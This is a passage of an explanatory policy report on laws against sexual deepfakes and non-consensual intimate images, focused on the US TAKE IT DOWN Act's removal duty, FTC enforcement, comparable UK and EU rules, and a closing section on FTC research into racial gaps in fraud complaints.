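England and Wales instead divide the cases by how old the person in the image appears to be. Queen Mary University of London's *Deepfakes and consent* explains that the new offence of making a fake applies only if the person appears to be an adult, while older laws forbid making indecent images of children. If a nudify tool puts a 16-year-old's face on a fully adult body, the result may therefore come under the adult offence, which has a six-month maximum sentence. Mills & Reeve think the child law arguably also covers requests to a tool like Grok but doubt that it is clear enough to enforce. Children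 are better protected than adults overall, but a prosecutor may have to decide how old a fabricated body looks before choosing a charge.

### Laws for candidates, performers and viewers

Other laws on synthetic media protect voters from deception and candidates from its effects. More than half of U.S. states ban deceptive AI-generated campaign media or require a disclaimer on it, according to *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer from the Institute for Law & AI. A candidate who appears in a sexual fake may be able to use both an election law and an intimate image law, while a schoolgirl can use only the second. Because nearly all of the victims are private individuals, election laws add little to the number of people the law covers.

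Likeness rights come from the entertainment business, where singers and actors earn money from a recognizable voice or face. The NO FAKES Act of 2026, a bill in the U.S. Senate, would extend such a right to everyone. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) reports that each person would control highly realistic computer-made copies of their voice and appearance, and that heirs could keep the right for up to 70 years. Liability would run from $5,000 per work for individuals to $750,000 for online services that do not comply.

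Because nudity would not be necessary, a realistic bikini picture or a removed headscarf could violate a right that Congress designed with performers in mind, even though both fall outside the federal intimate image laws. The performer whose body appears under another woman's face would still struggle, since viewers would see the other woman's likeness. The bill is not yet law. A measure matching its description cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*. A few senators had free speech concerns that they hoped to resolve before a full Senate vote. Denmark has prepared a similar change to its copyright law, and Bailie reports that people there still disagree about whether it belongs in copyright law.

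Labels on AI-generated content inform the people who view it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, originally due to apply from August 2026, requires suppliers of AI generators to mark the output in a machine-readable way. People who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose that the result is artificial, but the Act exempts personal, non-professional use. A pupil who uses AI at home to make a fake nude of a classmate therefore has no duty to label it.

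Labeling a sexual deepfake does little for the woman it depicts. Suppose a fake nude of a nurse circulates in her hospital with "AI-generated" printed across it. Nobody believes she posed for it, but her colleagues have still looked at a naked body with her face, and she has to work with them knowing that. The label can help if an employer or a relative might otherwise think the picture was real, but it doesn't make the picture less humiliating. On a site that specializes in sexual deepfakes, the label doesn't even correct a false belief, because visitors go there for fakes.

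The U.S. Senate accepted this point in the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, a bill on civil claims that it passed on January 13, 2026 but that still needed the House's approval. The bill's findings state that labels do not mitigate the harm, a legislative judgment rather than an experimental result, but one consistent with the nurse's case. The bill would count a realistic image as a forgery whatever its label or context implies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no such clause, so a defendant could argue that a reasonable person who views the picture "as a whole", with its label, can easily tell it from an authentic one. A label could then protect the person who made the image from prosecution even if it did almost nothing for the woman in it.

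### Narrow and broad definitions

In the United States, the First Amendment is one reason to keep definitions narrow. A court might apply strict scrutiny to the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which would require the government to show that the law is the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. The Congressional Research Service found that the highest courts of six states had upheld their states' intimate-image laws, most of them under this standard. The federal crime shares several features with those laws, including strict requirements about the offender's state of mind, a focus on identifiable people and an exception for matters of public concern. Each of these excludes some victims but may also help the law survive a constitutional challenge. It is less clear that all three are essential, because upholding a law that has them does not settle whether a law with only two would be constitutional.

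*Mapping AI Policy* reports that federal courts have blocked Hawaii's and California's election deepfake laws because laws that broad could discourage parody and satire. Those rulings are more relevant to proposals that would reach beyond intimate images. For example, a ban on any altered picture that degrades someone would cover a satirical image of a president in a diaper. The rulings have little bearing on fake nudes of private people, which contribute nothing to public debate.

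People also need fair warning of what is criminal, and "degrading" is harder to understand than "underwear". In the UK debate on March 2, 2026, the government asked for time to gather evidence so that new offences would not have "unanticipated consequences" (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026).

But a narrow list has to be extended each time abusers find something that is not on it, and the people they target have to wait for the change. Some men ejaculate on a photograph of a woman, who may be fully clothed in it, and share a picture of the result. Ministers initially meant to study this practice as part of the call for evidence. They decided to act sooner because they did not want victims to suffer in the meantime, according to Hanson and Levitt (2026) in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. Parliament added a separate offence in *Offences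 relating to semen-defaced images, intimate photographs or films and voyeurism*, a schedule to the Crime and Policing Act 2026. The official text marks the offence as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force.

One compromise would be to keep the present offence for intimate images, with no need to prove a motive, and to punish making or sharing other altered images only when the aim is sexual gratification or humiliation. That would cover many bikini pictures and malicious edits that remove a headscarf. Satirists also mean to humiliate, so the law would need an exception for matters of public concern. Some offenders would escape by claiming they were joking.

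Lawmakers could also use a broader definition for removing images than for imprisoning people, since a mistaken removal does much less harm to the person who posted the image than a mistaken conviction. The TAKE IT DOWN Act already does this to some extent, because a removal request requires no proof of harm or intent. But *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), published on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that the removal duty may reach more content than the crime does, and groups cited by the Congressional Research Service complain that users whose lawful posts are removed have no way to challenge a platform's good-faith decision.

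## Removal on the victim's request

Platforms have had to follow the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal procedure since May 19, 2026. They have no duty to look for intimate images and must act only after a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the procedure. Whether the duty extends to fakes is disputed, but the FTC's guide for businesses includes AI-created and AI-altered images among those a platform must remove. A court could still disagree, but a platform would take a considerable risk by relying on that.

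### Finding the image

A request has to include enough information for the platform to locate the image, which usually means a link. Someone who doesn't know about the image therefore can't request its removal, and someone who has heard about it but can't find it usually can't either. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, notes that a lot of synthetic NCII circulates in private groups, through disappearing messages that victims can't access.

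Searching for the image can also harm the victim further. *Mapping the Burden* (Harlan, Jo and Crockett, 2026), a Harvard review of the reporting systems of seven large platforms, warns that a woman's searches for her own images can push them higher in search results and recommendations. If she lives with an abusive partner, spyware on her phone may show him her searches.

Only the person depicted, or someone she has authorized, can request removal. A friend who finds the image can warn her but can't trigger the removal deadline.

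StopNCII.org, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, is meant to spare victims some of the searching. It converts an image into a hash, a code that works like a fingerprint, and participating platforms block uploads that match. The FTC recommends it to victims, but the user has to select the image from her own phone or computer. If a former partner leaks a photo she sent him, she probably still has the file. But she won't have a fake that a colleague made by running her work portrait through a nudify tool unless somebody sends it to her.

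### Signing the request

The victim must make the request in writing and include a signature, contact details, the location of the image, and a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the image is not consensual. The company that hosts the image therefore learns who the victim is. That could deter a teenager whose parents don't know, a man who hasn't told his family that he is gay, or a sex worker who keeps her legal name away from her work.

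The Act makes this easier by letting an authorized person sign and give contact details in the victim's place. A lawyer or charity could therefore deal with the platform for her, but she has to find one first. Harlan and colleagues found that Google gave the fullest list of support organizations, while X gave none.

Some older routes required more. *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) records what X required on its two forms before the Act.

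| What the person must supply | TAKE IT DOWN Act | X's nudity form, 2024 | X's copyright form, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Signature | Full name and signature | Full name and signature |
| Contact details | Any that work | Email address | Email and street address |
| Official ID | Not listed | Yes | No |
| Link to the original picture | Not listed | No | Yes |

However, the Act doesn't forbid platforms from asking for more. It requires the request to include "any relevant information" that would help the platform decide whether the publication was consensual, and a cautious company might think that includes a passport. If the request isn't valid until the victim sends one, the 48 hours don't start until then. The law firm ZwillGen says that what exactly triggers the duty is perhaps the most significant question the Act leaves unanswered.

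Victims without an account face a smaller obstacle. The FTC tells platforms to give them an easy way to file, and all seven platforms in the Harvard review had at least one. But some encouraged people to log in. Google promised "faster, more accurate help" to those who did, and Snapchat warned that it might be less able to investigate a report without a username. On the day the duty began, Indicator found no way to report a sexual deepfake on Bluesky without a profile.

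Adult performers have a further problem, because Meta, Google and Reddit describe NCII in their rules as non-commercial material. The Act's removal section contains no such limit. A moderator following the company's rules could therefore refuse a performer's legally valid request.

### Two days, and the copies

The platform must act as soon as possible and within 48 hours, which is fast for content moderation. In a 2022 study by the British charity Refuge, which Harlan and colleagues cite, more than half of the people who reported intimate image abuse never heard back from the platform.

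Removal on request is slow compared with how a post spreads. Qiwei and colleagues cite research in which attention to online content peaked within 30 hours and popular hashtags faded after 17 hours. Because the deadline runs from the request rather than the upload, a platform can comply after most of its eventual viewers have seen the image. While TikTok and X review a report, they hide the post only from the person who reported it. Removal still matters after the peak, for instance when an employer searches for the victim's name a year later.

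The platform must also make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "known identical copies". According to the FTC, this means victims don't have to report duplicates. That would be a change at X, where the researchers found in 2024 that reporting one post left the same picture up elsewhere, even on the same account.

But a cropped or mirrored picture may no longer be identical, and a new image generated from the same portrait certainly isn't. Someone with a nudify tool can make another version in minutes, and the woman must find and report that one too. Victims of synthetic NCII are again worse off than victims of a leaked photo, because the person leaking photos has a limited number of them.

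### Services outside the duty

A covered platform is a public website or app that mainly offers a forum for users' content, or one that publishes or hosts NCII in the regular course of its business. The Act excludes internet access providers and email, so if a man emails a fake nude of a woman to her whole office, she has nobody to send a removal request to.

It also excludes sites that mostly choose their own content, such as a newspaper with a comment section. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs the national helpline for NCII victims, lists this exclusion among its main concerns about the Act. It seems less serious than the others, because a site that regularly deals in NCII can't claim the exclusion.

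It is less clear whether the Act covers search engines. Harlan and colleagues treat Google Search as a covered platform, but it mainly links to pages on other people's sites, and a court might not consider that a forum for user-generated content. Google voluntarily accepts removal requests, but if Search is not covered, the Act does not help victims with leftover search results like those the Agora audits found for European politicians.

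The FTC says the law covers messaging apps, but a group chat still protects its members from outsiders. If the chat is also end-to-end encrypted, the company can't check other conversations for copies. Instagram recently dropped this kind of encryption from its messages. Harlan and colleagues expect the change to make more NCII reportable, though some advocates worry that it will reduce users' privacy, including that of women hiding from violent partners.

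An offshore site that trades in sexual deepfakes is legally a covered platform, but the FTC may find its operator as hard to reach as European authorities do.

### Complaints to the FTC

If the image is still up after 48 hours, the victim can complain at TakeItDown.ftc.gov. She names the platform, says where the image is, and describes what happened when she asked for its removal. One complaint can cover up to five images on the same platform, according to the FTC. She can also report a platform that has no removal process or a broken one.

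The FTC tells victims who complain that only platforms can remove an image and that its own job is to make sure they comply. It uses complaints to help choose which platforms to investigate. The Act gives a victim no right to sue a platform that ignores her request. To enforce the Act, the FTC must show that a platform failed to "reasonably comply", so a company with a decent system that mishandles one woman's request may not have broken the law.

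The agency began by reminding companies of their obligations. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 of them, including Meta, Alphabet, TikTok, Reddit and X, according to the FTC (2026). JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) reports that the agency sent warnings to 12 nudify sites on May 20, a day after the duty took effect. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counted as one violation, a platform that ignored 1,000 requests could owe about $53 million.

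The warning is more tentative than the headlines suggested. The FTC (2026) wrote that its staff had "reason to believe" each site was a covered platform and had no process for removal requests, but had made no formal determination. The sites had 48 hours to contact the agency about a plan to comply.

A nudify site with a public gallery is probably a covered platform, but one that makes a picture and delivers it to a single customer could argue that it doesn't "publish, curate, host, or make available" NCII in the sense Congress meant. However, "make available" is broad enough to support the FTC if it treats such a site as covered.

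Compliance would also achieve little. A nudify site could comply by adding a request form, but the form would be useless to a woman who doesn't know that someone uploaded her photo, and the customer would already have the picture. The FTC's older power over unfair business practices is a stronger tool. The agency used it in 2018 against EMP Media, which it accused of disclosing people's intimate images and personal information without their consent.

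As of early December 2026, no FTC lawsuit against a platform under the removal rules appears to be public. In September the agency was still asking victims to report platforms (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). In October it sued the operator of a service that allegedly falsely told sextortion victims it would identify the criminals and end the attacks, and a federal court temporarily halted the business, according to the FTC (2026). That case is about false advertising, though it may help people who are desperate to get images removed.

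Six months is a short time for a federal investigation, so the lack of a case is weak evidence of unwillingness to bring one. But it means platforms don't yet know what penalty a violation would bring in practice.

The most forceful action so far came from other agencies, the Justice and Homeland Security departments, which seized CFAKE and a sister site, SOCFAKE. *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), from the anti-pornography group NCOSE, calls these the first domain seizures under the Act. A seizure takes every image on a site offline at once, including those of women who never knew the site had images of them. It takes the authorities much more work than sending a letter, and they are unlikely to do it for a site with only a few victims.

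### The British and European versions

The British government announced its own 48-hour rule in February 2026, as an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. Parliament has since passed the bill, but some parts of the Act still had no start date months later, so platforms in Britain may not yet face the deadline.

Britain has also gone further than the United States on finding copies of intimate images. According to Harlan and colleagues, Ofcom, the online safety regulator, recommended in May 2026 that platforms use automated detection and StopNCII's hashes to find these images. The FTC only asks American companies to "consider" sharing hashes. Matching helps people who can't monitor dozens of sites, but someone still has to supply the first copy.

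The EU's Digital Services Act sets no fixed deadline for removing illegal content. A hosting service must decide on notices in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and it can become liable for illegal content if it knows about it and doesn't remove it "expeditiously". In a clear case, that might mean within hours. But a regulator has to argue about whether a delay of, say, four days was timely, while the FTC can enforce the 48-hour limit in the US Take It Down Act by comparing the times of the request and the removal.

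The European procedure is more generous in another respect: anyone may send a notice, so a teacher or friend who sees a fabricated nude can report it before the girl in it knows about it. The notice should normally include the sender's name and email address, unless it concerns child sexual abuse. However, the content must be illegal under EU or national law, so the same notice may succeed in one country and fail in another.

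### The audit of X

The best experiment on whether platforms honor such requests took place in 2024, before the United States had a removal law. Qiwei and colleagues, most of them at the University of Michigan, used AI to make nude pictures of five women who did not exist, and used facial recognition software to make sure the faces resembled no real person. Ten new accounts on X posted each picture once, for 50 posts in total. The researchers then reported 25 posts as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright violations, keeping the messages as similar as the two forms allowed.

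X removed all 25 pictures in the copyright group within 25 hours, taking about 20 hours on average, and temporarily suspended the accounts that had posted them. It removed none of the other 25 pictures in three weeks. The accounts that had posted those pictures received no penalty and no notice of a complaint.

X may have made about five decisions on the copyright reports rather than 25, because it handled them in batches and removed all the pictures of the same woman within minutes of each other. Even so, if X had randomly chosen five of 10 such batches to remove, the chance that all five would be copyright batches is only 1 in 252.

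The cause of the difference is harder to establish. The copyright reports were longer, because X had asked for more information when the researchers tried a short one, and they included a link to an original picture. The nudity form asked for official ID, which the invented woman did not have, though X never wrote back to request anything. The researchers attribute the result to the law, because platforms had a legal duty to process copyright complaints, while only X's own policy covered the nudity reports. They are probably right, since a company has little reason to build a fast copyright system unless the law requires one.

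On that reading, the audit supports the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes removal a legal duty rather than a company policy. But a copyright owner can sue a platform herself, while a victim of NCII has to hope that the FTC will. The audit doesn't show how much of X's speed came from having a legal duty and how much from the fear of being sued.

The study also could not test whether X treats victims equally, because all five pictures showed white women who looked to be in their twenties or thirties. The researchers chose them to keep bias from affecting the comparison and recommended that later studies vary skin tone and gender.

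### Why copyright favors the photographer

A victim who read about the audit might decide to file a copyright claim, but many victims can't honestly do so, because the copyright in a photo belongs to whoever took it. A woman who took a nude picture of herself owns the copyright. If her partner took it, he owns the copyright, and he may also be the person who posted the picture.

Synthetic images fit the copyright system even less well. A victim might have a claim if the nudify tool altered a selfie, but a photographer often owns the rights to a school portrait or wedding picture. X's form also required a link to the original. The researchers could supply one because they had made the pictures themselves, but a victim of a synthetic nude has no original nude photo to link to.

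A copyright claim can also endanger the person who files it. X sent the complete report, including the complainant's name and street address, to the accounts that had posted the pictures. If a woman has moved to get away from the man who posted them, revealing her address to him might be worse than leaving the pictures up.

Even people who own the copyright often fail to get intimate material removed outside the big platforms. *A Law of One's Own*, a companion study by Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), tracked 70,502 web addresses from 1,564 copyright complaints about such material. Hosts had removed only 4 percent of them within 48 hours, and more than half were still online after 60 days. Google removed pages from its search results somewhat faster.

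The same law got every picture off X in about a day. The most likely explanation for the difference is who received the complaints. Most of the reported material was on small websites, many of them beyond the reach of American courts, and an anonymous operator abroad has little reason to fear a legal threat. Most of the complaints came from performers protecting commercial work, so the figures may not apply exactly to private victims. But the sites with the most complaints about non-commercial images were also small. A 48-hour deadline will probably help a lot when a picture is on Instagram, but very little when it is on a site that exists to humiliate women.

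### What has changed since May 2026

Nobody appears to have published a test of actual removals since the Act took effect. Indicator checked 16 services three times in the week before the deadline and found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all but one, Apple's App Store. *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (Axios, 2026) reports that all the major platforms had set up a process, but advocates told Axios that companies reveal little about how they decide. X already had a reporting form in 2024, so having a form is weak evidence that a platform takes images down.

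Repeating the Michigan audit would be harder now. The Act protects an "identifiable individual", and an invented woman isn't one, so a platform could lawfully ignore a request about her. Researchers would need volunteers willing to have fake nudes of themselves posted, or victims willing to have their requests tracked.

The platforms' own figures don't show how often they fail to act on valid reports. Reddit received 137,536 reports of non-consensual intimate media in the first half of 2025 and acted on 49.7 percent of them. Some of the rest were presumably mistaken, but the total doesn't show how many. Harlan and colleagues found that only Reddit and X reported such media separately from other sexual content, and the Act doesn't require anyone to publish these figures. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to publish them voluntarily.

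### Lawful posts that come down

Many civil liberties groups opposed the TAKE IT DOWN Act because they expected platforms to remove too much. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves up an image after a valid request, but it is immune from claims if it removes a lawful post in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the result would be to "shoot first, ask questions never". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that copyright law, unlike the Act, lets users contest the removal of their posts and get them restored.

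How strong this incentive is depends on the FTC. Suppose that a post is worth $1 to a platform and that the FTC penalizes every valid request the platform ignores. Removal is then the cheaper choice if there is even a one-in-53,000 chance that the request is valid. If the FTC penalizes one ignored request in 10,000, the platform should remove the post when it thinks the request has at least a 19 percent chance of being valid. At one in 100,000, the expected penalty for ignoring a request that is certainly valid is 53 cents, and the platform has no financial reason to remove anything. (The numbers are invented, apart from the penalty, and leave out the company's reputation and the cost of checking.)

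Critics who expect over-removal and critics who expect platforms to ignore victims therefore disagree mainly about enforcement. Each group could be right about different companies. Pfefferkorn expects platforms close to the Trump administration, particularly X, to face few consequences, while more vulnerable platforms rush to show that they are trying to comply.

Pfefferkorn worries most about sex workers, trans people and political speech. A sex worker's posts are sexual, public and consensual, so a stalker or competitor posing as her can file a plausible request, and a moderator has two days to spot the fraud. The definition also creates a problem for trans people, because it covers women's bare nipples but not men's. If a moderator receives a request about a trans man's picture of his chest after surgery, they have to decide whether to apply the rule for women or for men, and the safe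 choice is to remove the picture.

Journalists are exposed because the exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but not to the removal duty. A news site that chooses its own content is probably excluded from that duty, but its posts on social media are not. A politician shown in a newsworthy nude photo could ask a platform to remove the photo from a news outlet's post. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the bill "for myself too", saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

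No count yet exists of false or mistaken requests under the Act. Harlan and colleagues cite data from Meta, whose users appealed 894,000 removals for adult nudity and sexual activity in the last quarter of 2025 and won 750,000 of those appeals, or 84 percent. This shows that moderators make many mistakes about nudity, but not that 84 percent of all removals were wrong, since people appeal when they think they have a good case. Most of these posts also probably had nothing to do with NCII.

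Harlan and colleagues reply that platforms should remove first and verify later. A lawful post can go back up after a few days with little lasting damage, while a nude picture left up during a review may reach the victim's family and be copied to other sites. This seems right for most posts, but the argument is weaker when a sex worker loses a week's income or a news report matters only before an election. The harm in these cases grows if someone files a false request every time the post returns.

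The reply also depends on an appeal that restores lawful posts, as Harlan and colleagues acknowledge, and the Act doesn't require one. The EU does better. Platforms there must explain a removal to the person who posted the content, and all but the smallest must consider a complaint about it. Congress could add an appeal without weakening the deadline if the image stayed down until the platform had decided. It shouldn't simply copy the procedure from copyright law, because the person who appeals may be the abuser, and under that procedure he would learn the name and address of the woman who complained.

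## Who complains and who gets a response: privacy and consumer law

When a platform ignores a woman's removal request and she complains to the FTC, the agency uses her complaint mainly to decide which companies to investigate. It treats fraud complaints in much the same way, and it has received millions of them, so economists can study who sends them.

Fraud complaints go into the Consumer Sentinel Network, a database that more than 2,000 law enforcement agencies can search. Agencies use it to find targets and spot trends that help them set priorities, according to the FTC's *Combating Fraud in African American and Latino Communities* (2016). Many complaints about similar calls, websites or payment methods can show investigators that an apparently isolated incident is part of a larger operation, ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports. But the person who complained may not benefit. *How We Use and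 Share Your Data*, a notice on the complaint site econsumer.gov, warns that many agencies sue to protect the public at large and don't intervene for individuals.

A group that complains less has less influence on which cases an agency brings. This also hurts members who never complain, because a lawsuit that shuts down a fraud protects them too.

The number of complaints from a group equals the number of victims times the average number of complaints per victim (the complaint-to-victim ratio). An agency usually sees only the total number of complaints. Most victims don't report to the authorities. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval 2024) cites a survey in which only 5 percent of people affected by fraud had complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau (BBB), a private nonprofit.

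### Nine frauds with a list of victims

Devesh Raval, an economist at the FTC, separated the two factors in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018). He studied nine companies that had faced legal action for fraud. He identified their victims from customer databases that the authorities had obtained, and he used Consumer Sentinel to find complaints about the same companies.

| Case | Main business | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Average loss |
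|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | Undisclosed | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.35 | $40–90 |
| Ideal | Payday loan applications | 2,010,169 | 1,403 | 0.70 | $30–40 |
| SimplePure | Dietary supplements | 681,124 | 650 | 0.95 | $90 |
| WinFixer | Computer security | 304,493 | 1,062 | 3.5 | $60 |
| Platinum | Payday loan applications | 69,576 | 510 | 7.3 | $110 |
| AdvStrategy | Business opportunities | 11,361 | 322 | 28.3 | $2,200 |
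| Guidance | Business coaching | 6,696 | 193 | 28.8 | $1,600–8,000 |
| PHLG | Money transfers for impostor scams | 2,641 | 289 | 109.4 | $500 |
| MoneyNow | Business opportunities | 1,801 | 259 | 143.8 | $2,800 |

Altogether, about 15.4 million victims filed about 9,000 complaints. An agency that ranked the companies by complaints would have put WinFixer ahead of SimplePure, which had more than twice as many victims. People complained far more often when they had lost thousands of dollars, so complaint counts are a particularly poor guide to frauds that take small amounts from many people.

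Raval then compared 28,604 ZIP codes. He estimated how each characteristic of an area, such as its income or racial makeup, affected the rate of victims and the rate of complaints. The difference between the two effects shows what happens to the complaint-to-victim ratio:

new ratio ÷ old ratio = exp[(effect on complaints − effect on victims) × change in the characteristic]

The ratio of complaints to victims fell by 61 percent as the Black share of an area's population rose from 0 to 100 percent, and by 43 percent for the same rise in the Hispanic share, with other characteristics held constant. If 1,000 victims in an area with no Black or Hispanic residents sent 10 complaints, 1,000 victims in an otherwise similar all-Black area would send about four. Most areas are mixed, and the formula implies a drop of about 38 percent for one that is half Black.

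The pattern held across very different frauds. The estimated drop for the Black share was between 49 and 88 percent in eight of the nine cases. The exception was PHLG, where about 90 percent of the complaints went to money transfer companies instead of the government or the BBB. For the Hispanic share, the estimated drop was between 38 and 73 percent in seven cases. Some cases had too few complaints to be conclusive on their own, and the results were statistically significant in six cases for the Black share and five for the Hispanic share.

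In the Ideal case, the victim rate in majority-Black ZIP codes was 162 percent above the national average, but the complaint rate was only 82 percent above it. An agency that looked only at complaints would have seen that the fraud hit Black neighborhoods harder but would have underestimated by how much.

The study compares areas rather than people, so it can't show that a Black victim is less likely to complain than a white victim on the same street. Raval also included only companies with at least 150 complaints and a finished legal case against them. A fraud whose victims all kept quiet could not be in his data, so the true differences might be larger.

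### Why some victims stay silent

The FTC had heard several explanations at its workshops for why Black and Latino victims might not complain. They might not know where to complain, might distrust the government, might expect no result, or might fear contact with officials because of their immigration status. Raval tested most of these explanations.

Raval rejects lack of information as the explanation for the gap because it remained large whether victims had lost a lot of money or a little. If information were the main problem, the gap should shrink when losses are large, since someone who has lost $2,800 almost certainly knows it and has a good reason to find out where to complain. But the drop associated with the Black share was larger in the cases with large losses (80 percent) than in those with small ones (52 percent). The drop associated with the Hispanic share was smaller with large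 losses (47 percent) than with small ones (76 percent). Raval's argument is therefore convincing for Black areas, but lack of information could explain part of the gap in Hispanic areas. The comparison is also imperfect, since all the large-loss victims had bought business opportunities or coaching, and such people may be unusual wherever they live.

He also doubts that distrust of government is the cause. In a long-running national survey, 26 percent of Black and 31 percent of Hispanic respondents agreed that most government administrators can be trusted to do what is best for the country, compared with 24 percent of white respondents. People who distrust the government should also be more willing to complain to the BBB, yet the gap appeared there too:

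| Change in the complaint-to-victim ratio as the share rises from 0 to 100% | Government complaints | BBB complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Black share, seven cases | −82% | −51% |
| Black share, Ideal only | −70% | −63% |
| Hispanic share, seven cases | −58% | −71% |
| Hispanic share, Ideal only | −58% | −74% |

The first row seems to support the distrust explanation, since the gap for Black areas was much larger in government complaints than in BBB complaints. However, the mix of government and BBB complaints varied a lot between cases. In the Ideal case, which had plenty of both, the difference between the two gaps was small enough that it could be due to chance. Distrust of government might contribute, but it can't explain why Black areas also sent the BBB so few complaints.

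Language barriers and fear of immigration enforcement explained the gap even less well. If they caused it, the gap should be largest in areas with many immigrants, but where half the residents were foreign-born, a higher Hispanic share was associated with more complaints per victim. These estimates are imprecise because areas with many Hispanic residents also tend to have many immigrants. The study also predates recent changes in immigration enforcement, which might have changed how safe people feel contacting a federal agency.

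Poverty did not explain the gap either. The gap was 61 percent for Black areas with a median household income of $30,000 and 66 percent for those with a median of $100,000.

The remaining explanation was alienation from society in general. In the same national survey, 39 percent of white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16 percent of Black and 17 percent of Hispanic respondents. A complaint about fraud mostly helps strangers, so someone who feels excluded may see little point in making one. Raval calls his evidence for this limited. It rests mainly on ruling out other explanations, and he had no measure of trust for the victims themselves. Past experience could also produce this pattern, because people whose earlier complaints to a landlord, a bank or the police achieved nothing could reasonably expect the next one to fail too.

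### Giving some complaints more weight

An agency could correct for under-reporting by giving more weight to complaints from areas where victims are less likely to complain. Raval calculated a weight for each ZIP code by dividing its predicted victim rate by its predicted complaint rate, then scaled the results so that the median ZIP code had a weight of 1. Half of all ZIP codes had weights between 0.86 and 1.19, while the median for majority-Black ZIP codes was 1.97. In Los Angeles, a complaint from Malibu or Santa Monica would count as slightly less than one complaint, and a complaint from South Central as more than two.

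Suppose an agency has received 100 complaints from area A about one company and 60 from area B about another, and has the staff to investigate only one company. By the raw count, it should investigate the first. If it gives complaints from area B a weight of 2, the totals become 100 and 120, and it should investigate the second.

Area B moves ahead only if its weight is above 1.67. Most majority-Black ZIP codes had weights between 1.45 and 2.54, and at 1.45 area B's 60 complaints would count as 87. Weighting is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for ranking areas with similar weighted counts.

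Weighting complaints also does nothing for a community that sends none. It doesn't produce more evidence either, because an investigator with 60 complaints has 60 possible witnesses, whatever the weighted total. Because the weights depend partly on the racial makeup of an area, an American agency that used them to allocate investigations might face a legal challenge. Using them to choose places for outreach or surveys would carry less risk.

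### More complaints per head, fewer per victim

*Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?* (Raval, 2019) seems to contradict the earlier study. It analyzed 7.1 million complaints from 2014 to 2018 and found that all-Black areas filed 43 percent more complaints per person than otherwise similar areas with no Black residents.

Both findings can be true because they have different denominators. The first study divided complaints by victims, and the second divided them by residents. If fraud is much more common in an area, its residents can send more complaints in total even though each victim is less likely to complain. Raval used his weights to estimate how common fraud was:

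| Compared with an area where the group's share is 0% | Fraud complaints per head | Estimated fraud victims per head |
|---|---|---|
| 100% Black | +7% | +161% |
| 100% Hispanic | −47% | +6% |

In all-Black areas, 2.61 times as many victims and a complaint-to-victim ratio 61 percent lower would produce about 1.02 times as many complaints, close to the observed 1.07. A reader of the raw complaint data would conclude that fraud was slightly more common in Black areas and about half as common in Hispanic ones, and would be badly wrong about both.

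These estimates assume that victims of other frauds behave like the victims in the nine cases. An FTC survey that did not depend on complaints supports the general picture for Black consumers. It found that 17.3 percent of African Americans had been victims of fraud in 2011, compared with 9.0 percent of non-Hispanic whites. The evidence on Hispanic consumers is less consistent. Their rate in the survey was 13.4 percent, but *Who is Victimized by Fraud?* (Raval, 2021), which covers 23 cases, found fewer victims per head in heavily Hispanic areas. That finding could reflect which frauds the FTC had chosen to pursue.

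Non-fraud complaints per person were 120 percent higher in all-Black areas, and complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which handles disputes with banks and lenders, were 273 percent higher. The CFPB could not tell whether this was because residents used different financial products, used them differently, were more willing to complain, or were treated worse by companies, according to a summary by the National Association of Attorneys General.

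The CFPB figures fit poorly with the view that alienation keeps people from complaining to institutions in general. One possible explanation is that a complaint to the CFPB can get someone money, while the FTC told people near the beginning of its old complaint form that it could not resolve individual cases. People who see little point in helping strangers might still complain when they could get something back. Nobody has tested this with a list of victims, and the higher numbers could reflect more problems with lenders.

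### An easier form

On October 22, 2020, the FTC replaced its online complaint form, which had seven steps and a confusing list of categories. The new form had two steps and asked people to tell their story at the start. It also put more emphasis on how reporting benefits others, with the slogan "Report to help fight fraud!"

Grosz and Raval compared daily complaints in the 60 days before and after the change. Online complaints rose by 28 percent, while complaints by phone, to the BBB and to the CFPB did not change significantly. The number of visitors to the site did not rise, so the extra complaints came from people who would previously have given up partway through the form.

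The increases differed little between groups, and most of the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

| Group | Increase in complaints |
|---|---|
| White consumers | 31% |
| Black consumers | 27% |
| Latino consumers | 24% |
| Asian consumers | 34% |
| Women | 32% |
| Men | 28% |

(The researchers inferred race and sex from names. When they also used ZIP codes to infer race, the increase was 32 percent for white consumers and 20 percent for Black consumers.)

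The redesign did not close the racial gap in complaints and may have widened it a little. In estimates based on ZIP codes, complaints rose among both Black and white consumers, but those from Black consumers fell by about 9 percent relative to those from white consumers. The paper interprets this as support for Raval's view that the difficulty of complaining did not cause the gap.

The form did help some people who had been less likely to complain. The average weight of a complaint, on Raval's scale, rose by about 9 percent, though part of that rise could have come from more people giving their ZIP code on the new form. The weights also reflect income, education and household size, so an area can be rated as less likely to complain for reasons other than race. Complaints also became shorter and easier to read, which suggests that less confident writers were finishing them.

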